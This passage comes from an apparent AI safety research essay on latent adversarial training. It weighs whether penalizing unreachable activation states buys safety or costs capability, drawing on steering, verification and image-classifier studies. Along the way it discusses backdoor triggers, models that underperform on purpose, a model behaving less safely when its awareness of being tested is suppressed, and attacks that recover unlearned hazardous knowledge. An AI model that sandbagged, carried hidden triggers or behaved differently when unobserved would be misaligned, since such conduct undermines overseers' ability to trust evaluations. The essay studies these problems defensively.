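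A state can pass this test even when it is far from every real activation. If the next weight matrix *W* gives *Wv* = 0 for some vector *v*, then *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*, however long *v* is. In a transformer this works only approximately, because normalization shrinks the rest of the activation when *v* is long. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) extend the idea from one matrix to all the later layers, and call the set of shifts that leave the output unchanged the behavioral null space. Such shifts should do little harm in LAT, since they don't raise the loss and so give the adversary no advantage.

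Wurgaft and colleagues tested whether activations that follow the real ones closely also give natural outputs. They asked questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and similar ones about months, letters and ages. For each correct answer they averaged the activations at layer 28, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the average output distributions. Then they replaced the model's activation with points along a path from one answer to another, for example from Tuesday to Friday. One path was a straight line between the averages *h*₀ and *h*₁, and the other followed the fitted curve:

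$$\pi_{\text{line}}(t)=(1-t)h_0+t\,h_1,\qquad \pi_{\text{curve}}(t)=c\big((1-t)u_0+t\,u_1\big)$$

Here *u*₀ and *u*₁ are positions along the curve, and *c* turns a position into an activation. At each point, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the output distribution *P* was from the nearest distribution *Q* on the output curve, using the Bhattacharyya distance, −log Σ√(*P*ᵢ*Q*ᵢ), which is zero when the two are identical. Averaged along the path, the distances were:

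| Task | Along the fitted curve | Along a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Probability passed through the days in order on the curved path, but on the straight path it jumped between days that aren't neighbors. In some tasks, unrelated tokens together had more probability than any answer near the midpoint of the straight path. Very probably, no prompt produces exactly the activations that lie between two days on the curve, yet the outputs there stay close to natural ones.

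The group also ran the experiment in reverse, searching for activations that would produce outputs along the output curve. The resulting paths followed the activation curve better than a straight line did. For weekdays, the share of variation explained (R²) was 0.77, against 0.42 for the line. But they searched only within 32 directions that already captured much of the variation in real activations, so the result is only weak evidence of what an unrestricted search would find.

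Density and behavior agree fairly well in these tasks, but the tasks are simple, with one-token answers in a known order. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal among the concepts that still need testing, and it is the one that matters most for LAT.

A behavior test's strictness depends on what it compares. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers with a standard deviation of 100 and a mean of 300 or 700. The model learned to predict numbers with the same mean and spread. Steering its activations along a straight line from one case toward the other could give predictions with the intended mean of 500 but far too wide a spread. The steered state would pass a test that compares only means, but fail one that compares its whole distribution with those from lists with a constant mean.

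But the same model also makes widely spread predictions on real input. When the mean of a list changed from 300 to 700 partway through, the spread of the predictions grew and took about 300 tokens to settle. Similarly, an output split between Monday and Thursday looks unnatural compared with answers to simple arithmetic questions, but it would be correct for a prompt that leaves the day open. So a state that fails a test based on a narrow set of prompts may pass when the set is wider.

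### How capability falls as the shift grows

Steering studies have also measured how much capability a model loses as the shift gets larger. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, explain the loss with a quantity they call validity. It runs from 0 to 1, and they assume that it falls as an activation moves away from the manifold. For steering of strength *m* ≥ 0, they model average validity as

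$$D(m)=\left(1+\frac{(m-m_+)^2}{L_+}\right)^{-p_+}$$

with separate constants for negative *m*. Here *m*₊ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the manifold, *L*₊ controls how slowly validity falls, and *p*₊ sets the shape of the tail. The log-odds of a usable answer are then β*D*(*m*) + *b*. Xu and colleagues fitted this curve to Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B on three sets of behaviors, and R² was between 0.96 and 0.99.

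The fit is less informative than it looks because Xu and colleagues never measured distance from a manifold. They assumed the form of *D*(*m*) and fitted eight constants to each curve, enough to match most smooth humps. Their results show that capability declines smoothly as steering gets stronger, but not that leaving the manifold causes the decline. The measure of capability is also narrow. It accepts only two prewritten answers as usable, so a good answer worded differently counts as a loss of capability.

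*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) instead measured how much steering lowered scores on standard tests. Raj steered four chat models of seven or eight billion parameters toward and away from seven behaviors, such as refusal and flattery, which makes 56 combinations. For each one, Raj chose the strongest useful steering that lowered scores on three benchmarks of knowledge and common sense by at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, then tested that choice on new questions. The choice passed if the behavior still changed and the drop on every benchmark stayed within the limit, allowing for sampling error.

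With a limit of 1 point, 32 of the 56 combinations had no usable setting, and only 9 of the other 24 survived. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 survived, and with a limit of 5 points, 43 of 56 did. Raj notes that sampling error alone may have caused some of the failures at 1 point.

Even the settings chosen under the 3-point limit worsened performance on other measures. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell by 10 points on average, though with only 64 questions the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6%. It tended to rise more when the shift was longer relative to the typical length of an activation (a rank correlation of 0.82). A steered state can therefore pass a behavior test on three benchmarks and fail on a fourth.

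However, the learned shifts raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while random shifts of the same length hardly changed the target behaviors, so length alone does not explain the effect.

These steering studies do not measure over-conservatism, because they perturb a model at run time and do not train it to withstand the perturbation. Xu and colleagues did train some of their interventions, including small weight changes, but setting the strength to zero restores the original model. LAT changes the weights permanently, so its side effects appear on ordinary prompts with no perturbation. Raj's 10-point drop is therefore not an estimate of LAT's side effects.

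### Did the perturbation find a mechanism or create one?

A perturbation does not change the weights, so if the later layers turn a perturbed activation into a harmful answer, the weights already allow that computation. The computation matters only if some prompt would trigger it.

The same issue arises in interpretability research, where scientists change a model's activations to learn how it works. Grant and colleagues show that common ways of doing this move activations off their natural distribution. Even combining parts of real activations can produce an unrealistic one. For example, if real activations fill a disc of radius *r*, combining the first coordinate of one point on the edge with the second coordinate of another can give a point *r*√2 from the center, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless divergence, such as a shift in the behavioral null space, from "pernicious"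 divergence, which triggers computations that never occur with natural activations.

Their small example shows how hard the two can be to tell apart. A network has four inputs and three hidden units:

$$\begin{aligned}u_1&=\max(0,\ 0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5)\\ u_2&=\max(0,\ h_2-0.5)\\ u_3&=\max(0,\ h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)\end{aligned}$$

It assigns an activation to class A if the three units sum to more than zero, and otherwise to class B. The real class A activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which score 0.25 through *u*₁ and 0.5 through *u*₂. The real class B activations, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), both score 0. *u*₃ is inactive for all four.

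Steering the class B activations by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which scores 0.5, and (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), which scores 0.25. The network assigns both to class A. The second reaches class A through *u*₁, as a real activation does, but the first does so entirely through *u*₃. Telling them apart requires a test on the hidden units. A distance test fails because each lies about 0.87 from the nearest real activation, and a test on outputs fails because their scores equal those of the two real class A activations.

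The effect of such a divergence can also stay hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues added a context input and a third class, C, to the network. With the first steered activation, the network chose class C once the context value passed 0.75, whereas no value below 1 had that effect on real activations. Grant and colleagues add that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim a researcher wants to support.

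Liu and Chen tested this in four real language models of up to seven billion parameters by planting hidden pathways, either as new units or as extra input to existing ones. Each pathway stayed inactive on every test prompt and switched on just above the highest value those prompts produced. Liu and Chen then changed activations to flip the model's choice between two words, such as "he" and "she". If switching off the planted pathways reversed the new choice, the change had worked through the wrong mechanism.

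Distance did not identify the wrong-mechanism cases. Liu and Chen report how often a wrong-mechanism case scores as more unusual than a genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest real activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the wrong-mechanism cases tended to lie closer to real activations than the genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change tip the decision, while a genuine change often has to be larger. Mahalanobis distance did better in some models and worse in others.

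A test on the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen recorded the normal range of each unit on real prompts with the same answer, then reran the model with every later unit held within its range. If *M* is the margin between the two answers before this change and *M*′ the margin after it, the score is

$$\frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(M)\,(M-M')\big)}{\text{typical margin on real prompts}}$$

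The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range. When every unit stayed within range and only the combination was abnormal, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A refined version did better in some of those cases, but no test was reliable in all of them.

LAT's adversary uses gradient search, as did one of the methods Liu and Chen tested. On the pronoun task, when planted pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of that method's successes depended on those pathways. On a grammar task, where the models' own signal was stronger, the share ranged from under 1% to 76%. In unmodified models, ordinary interventions almost never depended on out-of-range units. However, that check would have missed nearly all pathways that keep each unit within its normal range, so it doesn't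 show that unmodified models lack such pathways.

An unusual direction can also reveal an ability the model already has. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *Activation Flow*, recovered hidden abilities in models made to underperform on purpose, using shifts nearly at right angles to the direction that separates honest from dishonest runs. They did not test whether the shifted activations stayed near the manifold. But a single fixed shift raised accuracy on new questions. It could not have contained their answers, so the ability must have been in the model. LAT's adversary fits a separate perturbation to each example, so some of the model's output may come from the perturbation itself.

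A pathway that no natural input uses is a source of error for an interpretability researcher, but for a safety developer it could be exactly what LAT is meant to find. The pathway behind a hidden trigger is also inactive on every prompt the developer has tried, and when triggered it produces activity outside any range measured on those prompts. Liu and Chen could call their pathways wrong because they had planted them. A developer who finds a similar pathway under perturbation doesn't know whether some untested prompt would activate it, and none of the three tests can settle that when based on ordinary prompts.

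## When penalizing unreachable states is justified, and when it is over-conservative

A developer can justify penalizing states that may be unreachable without knowing which ones are. If a model is safe on a large set of states, it is also safe on every subset. So if the large set includes every state that prompts can produce, the unreachable states in it do not weaken the guarantee. Optimization researchers call enlarging a set this way a relaxation, and they do it because the larger set is easier to search.

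### The relaxation argument

Let *a* stand for all of a prompt's activations at one layer, *R* for the set of such arrays that prompts can produce, and *B* for the perturbation region around all the training prompts together. Let *c*(*a*) be a failure score, for example the probability that the later layers produce a catastrophic output when they start from *a*. Let η be the highest score that the developer will tolerate. The argument has two premises:

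- Coverage: every state in *R* that scores above η lies in *B*.
- Feasibility: training can lower the score to η or less everywhere in *B* and still leave a useful model.

If both hold and the training succeeds, no prompt can produce a state that scores above η, because every state a prompt can produce lies in *B*, where all scores are at most η. The developer does not have to work out which states in *B* are reachable. Casper and colleagues use this reasoning when they call latent attacks a relaxation of attacks on inputs and suggest that LAT could support stronger assurances in high-stakes uses.

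Coverage has to hold for the trained model. Training changes the layers both before and after the perturbation, so *R*, *B* and *c* all change too. A bad computation may disappear, or it may move to a place where the adversary doesn't find it, and the loss falls in either case. A commenter on Jermyn's essay *Latent Adversarial Training* raised this worry, suggesting that the training might push a model toward scrambled internals.

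Christiano set two conditions for any scheme based on pseudo-inputs, which Hubinger quotes in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. It must still be "easy enough" for the model never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input, and it must be easy for the adversary to find a pseudo-input on which the model does behave unacceptably, if one exists. Neither condition mentions coverage, because a description such as "an input that contains X" already refers to real inputs. A perturbed activation has no such link to real inputs, so LAT needs a separate argument for coverage.

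The two conditions pull against each other. Allowing more pseudo-inputs makes the adversary's search easier and the model's task harder. Hubinger's example of going too far is to allow the pseudo-input "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone". No model can behave well on inputs that the adversary has defined by the model's bad behavior. (Hubinger goes on to replace the strict boundary between allowed and forbidden pseudo-inputs with weights for how likely each one is in use.)

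Jermyn describes the equivalent problem in activation space. An adversary that can change the final layer's activations without restriction can always make a model output the word "kill", so training the model never to output it achieves nothing. Jermyn treats an adversary that always succeeds as a sign that the limits on what it can change are too loose.

### A relaxation that guarantees safety

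Christiano describes verification, the attempt to prove that no input makes a system fail, as another way of enlarging the set of allowed attacks. The most direct proof would check every input, but it would be far too long to write down. A proof system shortens the proof by giving the adversary more options than real inputs offer. In some proofs based on linear programming, for example, the adversary may attack an extrapolation of the model instead of the model itself. If the extra options are well chosen, proving that this stronger adversary fails takes much less work than checking every input.

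For example, suppose a small network takes a number *x* between −1 and 1, computes two hidden values, *h*₁ = *x* and *h*₂ = −*x*, and outputs their sum. An output above 1 counts as a failure. The network never fails, because every real input gives an output of 0. A simple verifier records only that each hidden value lies between −1 and 1. It therefore has to allow for the pair (1, 1), which would give an output of 2, so it cannot certify the network.

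The verifier's square of allowed pairs contains every pair that an input can produce, so whenever the verifier certifies a network, the certificate is valid. Verification researchers call a relaxation with this property "sound". Certified training, developed mainly on image classifiers, builds sound bounds into the training loss.

### The gap and its price

The pair (1, 1) is a failure that cannot happen, and the verifier's trouble with it is a simple case of over-conservatism. In general, the gap is the difference between the worst failure score over the whole region and the worst over its reachable part:

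$$G=\max_{a\in B} c(a)\;-\;\max_{a\in B\cap R} c(a)$$

In the small network, with the output as the score and the square as the region, *G* is 2 − 0 = 2. A large gap is harmless if the developer can close it cheaply. Write *U*(θ) for the capability of a model with weights θ on ordinary prompts. The price of closing the gap is

$$K=\max_{\theta:\ c\le\eta\ \text{on}\ B\cap R} U(\theta)\;-\;\max_{\theta:\ c\le\eta\ \text{on}\ B} U(\theta)$$

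*K* measures over-conservatism as lost capability. The left term is the capability of the best model that is safe on the reachable part of the region, and the right term is the capability of the best model that is safe on the whole region. *K* cannot be negative, because safety on the whole region is a stricter requirement.

In the small network, *K* is zero. Halving both final weights lowers the worst output over the square to 1, which the verifier accepts, and leaves the output on real inputs at 0. There is no reason to object to penalizing an impossible failure when the penalty does not hurt performance.

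Penalizing unreachable states does more harm when the model needs the same representations for legitimate work. Suppose a model screens email for fraud. To recognize a fraudulent message, it may have to represent what a fraudster would write next. An adversary might amplify that representation until the model writes the fraud itself, even if no prompt can make it do so. Training that weakens the representation removes this failure but also makes the model worse at detecting fraud.

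The drop in a model's benchmark scores after LAT does not measure *K*. The drop is relative to the original model, so part of it may come from removing failures that prompts can trigger, and another part from a training run that missed a better solution. Nobody can calculate *K* directly either, because nobody can list the reachable states. Any estimate of *K* has to count near-reachable states as part of *R*, because almost no perturbed state is exactly reachable.

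### Why a ball of activations can miss the trigger

LAT's usual region is a ball of radius ε around the activations of each training prompt. Unlike the verifier's square, a ball does not have to contain all the reachable states. In the small network, a ball of radius 0.5 around (0, 0), the hidden values for *x* = 0, includes (0.3, 0.3), which no input produces, and leaves out (1, −1), which *x* = 1 produces. If the network failed only when *x* = 1, the adversary could search the entire ball without finding the failure, while the developer used training effort to make states like (0.3, 0.3) safe.

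So a ball can be over-conservative and still fail to protect. The same happens in the RSA-2048 example if the switch takes a value of 600 after a true factorization and the adversary can move activations by only 4. LAT is a relaxation only if the adversary has no size limit.

Enlarging the ball until it contains every reachable state would restore the guarantee. Replying to a comment on the essay, Jermyn suggested capping the adversary's changes at the largest activation the weights could produce. In a plain network with *N* neurons per layer, *d* layers, and inputs and weights no larger than about 1, each layer can multiply the largest activation by at most about *N*, so the cap is roughly *N*ᵈ. With 4,096 neurons and 32 layers, that is about 10¹¹⁵. Jermyn noted that the actual weights give a tighter bound. Real language models also keep their activations far smaller by normalizing them.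 But any limit loose enough to include every reachable state would also include enormous numbers of destructive ones, which would make the training requirement less feasible to meet.

Limits meant to keep the adversary realistic can also exclude a trigger. To keep attacks out of irrelevant parts of the space, Casper and colleagues clip all perturbed activations to a single range, from the lowest to the highest value that any neuron takes on the unperturbed examples in the same training batch. If the RSA-2048 switch were a single neuron that caused bad behavior only above 300, and the highest activation in the batch were 50, clipping would hold the switch at or below 50, so the adversary could not flip it directly at any ε. Clipping would not prevent the adversary from flipping a switch with a threshold of 3.

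LAT can rely on a shared mechanism instead of full coverage. In the cake example, that mechanism is the later layers that respond to the switch. If training stops those layers from responding to the switch, it also protects against the real trigger, even though the region never included the real trigger's state.

This is a claim about how training generalizes, and it can be wrong. The model might learn to ignore the switch only when the rest of the residual stream represents flour and eggs. Training would then drive the loss to zero without changing how the model responds to a real factorization.

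The four-input network that Grant and colleagues built shows another way that penalizing unreachable states can fail. Suppose class A is the failure. Training against the steered activation that reaches class A through *u*₃ could succeed just by disabling *u*₃. No real activation uses *u*₃, so every real failure would remain.

### Penalizing catastrophes, and penalizing every wrong answer

Whether training can make a model safe across a whole region depends heavily on what counts as a failure. An untargeted attack with the ordinary training loss gives a full-loss penalty, which charges the model for any departure from the desired output *y*. A failure-only penalty charges it only for catastrophic outputs, and only above the tolerated level:

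$$\text{full-loss:}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),y\big)\qquad\quad \text{failure-only:}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\max\big(0,\ c(f(x)+\delta)-\eta\big)$$

It may be impossible to bring a full-loss penalty close to zero. Take two prompts of equal length with different correct next tokens, such as questions about the capitals of France and Italy, and suppose their activations are no more than 2ε apart. The midpoint *m* then lies within ε of both. At *m* the model gives a single set of probabilities, and the probabilities of the two answers cannot add up to more than 1:

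$$P_m(\text{Paris})+P_m(\text{Rome})\le 1$$

At least one answer therefore has a probability of one half or less, so its loss, −log *P*, is at least log 2, or about 0.69. Training the later layers cannot avoid this loss, but training the earlier layers can, by moving the two prompts' activations further apart. For example, scaling up all the activations makes a perturbation of size ε relatively weaker without making the model any safer on real prompts.

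The conflict gets worse as coverage improves. If the region around each prompt contained the activations of every other prompt of the same length, the adversary could turn a question about cake into a question about France. A low full loss would then require the same output for all these prompts, so the model would have to ignore their content.

A failure-only penalty avoids this conflict. At the midpoint the model may answer Paris, answer Rome or produce nonsense, and none of these is catastrophic. Christiano's hope for verification depends on requirements like this, which a model can meet with room to spare. He is mainly concerned with malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do something actively bad. A model with random weights outputs gibberish and so almost never fails in that way, which makes the requirement easy to meet on its own. The difficulty is in meeting it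 while keeping the model's abilities.

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger also takes his notion of acceptable behavior from Christiano. A developer should be satisfied with a model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average, and requiring acceptable behavior should not make a hard problem much harder. Under this notion, a model must perform well on average but only acceptably in the worst case. A full-loss penalty on perturbed activations is stricter, because it requires the model to perform well in the worst case too.

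Failure-only penalties also require someone to decide what counts as a catastrophe at a state that corresponds to no input. Christiano recognized this problem when he proposed extending a catastrophe-checker from real inputs to the adversary's larger set of options. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whatever the prompt was, but "yes" can be a safe or deadly answer depending on which question about doubling a dose was asked. If a perturbed state lies between two such questions, there is no fact about which one the model is answering. The penalty is therefore clearly defined only for outputs that are bad in every context, or nearly every one.

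Sheshadri and colleagues' targeted version of LAT falls between the two penalties. Its adversary searches only for a specified harm, but its weight update raises the probability of one particular harmless completion, often a refusal, so it requires more than the absence of harm. If the activations of "How do I kill a Python process?" lie inside the region around a request for help with a murder, this update pushes the model to refuse both. An update that only lowered the probability of the murder instructions would leave the programming answer unchanged.

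### Whether failure under tampering says anything about prompts

Mishra and colleagues use their result about unreachable states to criticize a common inference in safety research, that a model's safety training is brittle if steering makes the model comply with harmful requests. The paper compares steering to a brain-computer interface that moves a muscle with an outside signal, bypassing the body's own motor control. Failure under steering shows that a model is sensitive to internal changes, but it is not evidence of risk from users who can only type prompts. The paper recommends that benchmarks report the two kinds of vulnerability separately. By the same reasoning, training a model against internal perturbations would direct effort at a danger that most users cannot create.

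Casper and colleagues can accept nearly all of this, because they developed LAT to make models robust to inputs nobody foresaw, not to stop an attacker who can edit activations.

Mishra and colleagues also criticize a different inference from the one LAT needs. They deny that failure under a perturbation implies failure on some prompt. LAT assumes that safety under every perturbation in a region implies safety on every prompt whose activations lie in that region. This holds even if no prompt produces any of the failures the adversary finds. The criticism does apply to the capability lost through LAT. If nearly all the failures in the region are impossible, the developer gives up capability mostly to prevent failures that could never occur.

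Requiring proof that a state is reachable before penalizing it would be too strict, though. For example, a model might misbehave on any text whose SHA-512 hash, a 512-bit value that anyone can compute from the text, is all zeros. Such a text very probably exists, because there are far more texts than possible hashes, but nobody has proved it. A developer who waited for proof would leave the trigger in place.

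Mishra and colleagues mention a less exotic case. Anthropic reported that Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests, but that steering to suppress its awareness of being tested increased unsafe behavior, to 8% in one trial with one steering vector. The steered activations probably don't exactly match those produced by any prompt, but they may approximate those of a model in ordinary use that doesn't think it is being tested, which is hard to reproduce in a test. The steering may also have damaged something else in the model. Comparing its effect with that of random vectors of the same length would help tell these explanations apart.

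The engineering argument for LAT allows for impossible stresses. *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing* (Casper, 2024) compares the method to designing a building with a safety factor of five, so that it can bear five times the greatest load it should ever carry. This works for buildings because loads have an order, and a floor that holds fifty tons will also hold ten. Activation space has no such order, so a model can withstand every perturbation of length 4 and still fail on a prompt whose activations lie further out or in a direction the adversary never tried. A higher safety factor also requires more steel, which is one reason engineers limit it.

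### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Casper also hypothesized that a model's robustness to internal attacks predicts its robustness to unforeseen prompts. Che, Casper and colleagues tested this the following year in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight versions of the model from each method, and added one further published model, for a total of 65. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt attacks and six that tampered with activations or weights, and measured how much each attack raised the model's score on a multiple-choice biology test.

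Models that were more vulnerable to perturbed activations also tended to be more vulnerable to the prompt attacks. In a statistical model that predicted the outcome of the worst prompt attack, including tampering results among the four predictors raised the correlation between prediction and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83. These patterns would be surprising if internal failures had nothing to do with prompts, as a strong reading of the criticism would imply.

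The evidence is weaker on coverage. If a set of attacks contained every prompt attack, its best attack would always do at least as well as the best prompt attack. Brief fine-tuning on relevant text, which changes the model's weights, came close to this. The better of two such attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues make no such claim for perturbed activations. Against a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, fine-tuning did as well or better on 60 models, and most correlations weakened. Only those for deleting weights and for fine-tuning on harmless text remained clear.

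A parallel experiment on jailbreaks found no reliable correlation between tampering and the standard prompt attacks, which Che and colleagues attribute to having only nine models. Tampering did correlate well with a private multi-turn jailbreak. The 65 biology models also all come from one original model, and most are successive versions from the same eight training runs, so Che and colleagues do not treat their p-values as formal tests.

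A strong correlation between failures under perturbation and failures on prompts would show that perturbations are a good test of a model. But a good test can become a poor one once developers train on it, so the correlation would not show that LAT works. For LAT to work, removing failures under perturbation must also remove failures on prompts.

One pair of the biology models allows a relevant comparison of an unlearning method called RMU with and without LAT. Under the best prompt attack, accuracy rose from 0.26 to 0.34 without LAT and from 0.32 to 0.39 with it. The increases are nearly equal, so LAT did not noticeably help. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single pair, and because Che and colleagues reported the version of each method that best balanced forgetting and general ability, not versions matched for either.

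A better test would plant triggers in several copies of a model and then train the copies without showing them the triggers. Casper and colleagues included one necessary control, training under random perturbations of the same size as the adversary's, to show whether searching for failures improves on adding noise. Measuring over-conservatism requires another control, which restricts the adversary to states that pass some test of realism. If training with the restricted and unrestricted adversaries removed the same triggers and made the models resist the same new attacks, any difference in the models' capability would be an estimate of *K*. If training with the unrestricted adversary removed triggers that the restricted one left in place, then the states that looked impossible were worth penalizing.

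## What image classifiers showed about the cost of unreachable states

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers ran a similar comparison on image classifiers. Some trained one network against realistic perturbations and another against unrestricted ones. Others trained networks to be correct even at hidden states that no permitted image produces, and reported how much this reduced accuracy. Images suit such experiments because a pixel's brightness can change by any small amount and an image generator can serve as a working definition of a realistic image.

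An adversarial example is an image that a classifier gets wrong after small changes to its pixels, often too small for a person to notice. Anyone can send a classifier such an image, so it is a reachable input even if it is off-manifold, meaning unlike any natural photograph. Strictly unreachable states appear only in the hidden layers, in work on certified training.

### Perturbations made inside an image generator

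*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) introduced FONTS, a dataset for which the set of realistic images is known exactly. It consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. A program, dec, turns a list of these settings *z* into an image dec(*z*), and the manifold is the set of images dec can produce. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, the researchers trained generative models to approximate the manifold.

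Writing *C* for the whole classifier, the two attacks they compared are:

$$\text{regular:}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(C(x+\delta),y\big)\qquad\quad \text{on-manifold:}\ \max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta}\mathcal{L}\big(C(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),y\big)$$

The norm ‖·‖∞ is the largest change to any single entry. A regular attack could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the changes looked like random noise. An on-manifold attack changed the settings, for example by tilting the letter.

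Regular attacks left the manifold almost at right angles. The closest image to the attacked one that the program could draw was nearly always the original, so the distance from the manifold was about the length of the perturbation. Stutz and colleagues explain that a well-trained classifier has a low, nearly constant loss on realistic images around a given one. The loss therefore rises fastest in directions that lead away from realistic images, and a gradient search follows those directions. If a language model already behaves well on ordinary prompts, LAT's adversary will probably tend to leave the activation manifold for the same reason.

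Training against on-manifold attacks made the classifiers more accurate on ordinary test images, especially when training images were scarce. Training against regular attacks made them less accurate on FONTS and on clothing images. Stutz and colleagues attribute this loss to the network having to learn noise patterns on top of its actual task. On FONTS, training on 1.5 to 2 times as many labeled images made up the loss.

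The gains from on-manifold training depended on the quality of the generator. They nearly disappeared on clothing images, where the generative models were poorer. They also disappeared when one model covered all the classes, because the adversary could then turn one letter into another while the training label stayed the same. LAT with a full-loss penalty has the same problem.

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the comparison on photographs. They took 76,680 images from ten broad categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos, and trained an image generator on the training portion. They then replaced each photo with the closest image that the generator could produce. Every image in the resulting dataset, On-Manifold ImageNet, lies exactly on a known manifold. They trained classifiers against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel,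 against changes of up to 0.02 in the generator's internal code, or against both. Accuracy on the test images, in percent, was:

| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | On-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Against pixel attacks | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 |
| Against on-manifold attacks | 78.10 | 0.25 | 27.53 |
| Against both | 77.96 | 37.86 | 20.53 |

Adversarial training with pixel attacks lowered the classifier's accuracy by 1.4 points. Training with on-manifold attacks, which are restricted to realistic images, raised accuracy by 3.4 points but left the classifier almost defenseless against pixel attacks. Pixel training also gave little protection against on-manifold attacks.

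The results in the last row complicate any simple tradeoff. Adding pixel attacks to on-manifold training lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.14 points and accuracy under on-manifold attack by 7 points, and it raised accuracy under pixel attack from almost nothing to 38%. The combined training also did best on simulated fog, which none of the classifiers had trained on. It reached 31.78% accuracy there, compared with 19.76% for pixel training and 22.39% for on-manifold training. But it used two adversarial images for each one the other methods used, so some of the benefit may come from the extra training signal.

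Lin and colleagues also tested the classifiers on the original photos, which the generator reproduces only approximately. The ordinary classifier's accuracy dropped to 67.21%, while the one trained against pixel attacks scored 71.08%, so training on unrealistic perturbations improved accuracy on these slightly unfamiliar images. Whether such training reduces capability can therefore depend on which inputs the developer tests.

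### An early version of latent adversarial training

In 2019, Kumari, Singh and colleagues moved the attack from the pixels to a hidden layer in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, and called the method latent adversarial training. They chose the perturbation size by measuring how far adversarial images moved that layer's activations, which ties the size to shifts that real inputs cause. They started with classifiers already trained against pixel attacks and trained them for at most five more passes through the data.

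On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, accuracy under pixel attack was 53.84% after LAT, compared with 47.12% after the same amount of further pixel training. Ordinary accuracy was also slightly higher, at 87.80% compared with 87.27%. On a subset of ImageNet, LAT raised accuracy under attack from 17.52% to 22.00% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 91.83% to 89.86%. Random noise at the same layer made little difference on any dataset, so the search for harmful perturbations mattered.

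The earlier pixel training had already lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 95.01% to 87.25%, so most of the accuracy lost in making the model robust was gone before LAT began. LAT's small side effects therefore don't show that hidden-layer penalties are nearly harmless. Casper and colleagues later included an ImageNet classifier in their own tests of LAT.

### Interval bounds on a two-pixel image

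Certified training aims for a proof that no permitted change to an image can alter the classifier's answer. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) describes one method, which constructs a convex shape that contains all the activations permitted images can produce, and trains the network to do well on the entire shape. The simplest shape is a box, with one interval for each hidden unit. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes this box layer by layer.

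Take an image with two pixels, *x*₁ and *x*₂, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Both are 0.9, and each may change by up to 0.1, so each lies between 0.8 and 1.0. A two-layer network computes

$$h_1=\max(0,\ x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\ x_1-x_2),\qquad m=2.1-h_1-h_2$$

The margin *m* is the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one, so the network is right whenever *m* is positive.

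For a weighted sum, IBP puts the center of each interval through the sum as if it were an ordinary input, then computes the new radius by multiplying the old radii by the absolute values of the weights and adding them up. For the maximum with zero, it applies the maximum to both ends of the interval:

| Quantity | Center ± radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ and *x*₂ | 0.9 ± 0.1 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
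| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 1.8 ± 0.2 | 1.6 to 2.0 |
| *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 0 ± 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| *h*₁ | 1.8 ± 0.2 | 1.6 to 2.0 |
| *h*₂ | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| *m* | 0.2 ± 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.5 |

The interval for *m* extends below zero, so IBP cannot certify the network. Yet the network classifies every permitted image correctly, because *m* never falls below 0.1. *m* equals 2.1 − 2*x*₁ when *x*₁ is the larger pixel, and 2.1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂ otherwise.

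The failures are around one corner of the hidden box, where *h*₁ is 2.0 and *h*₂ is 0.2. Among permitted images, *h*₁ reaches 2.0 only when both pixels are 1.0, and then *h*₂ is 0. To produce the corner, *x*₁ would have to be 1.1, which is brighter than white. Every point in the box with a negative margin needs *x*₁ above 1.05, so no image can produce these failures. Permitted images reach exactly half of the box's area.

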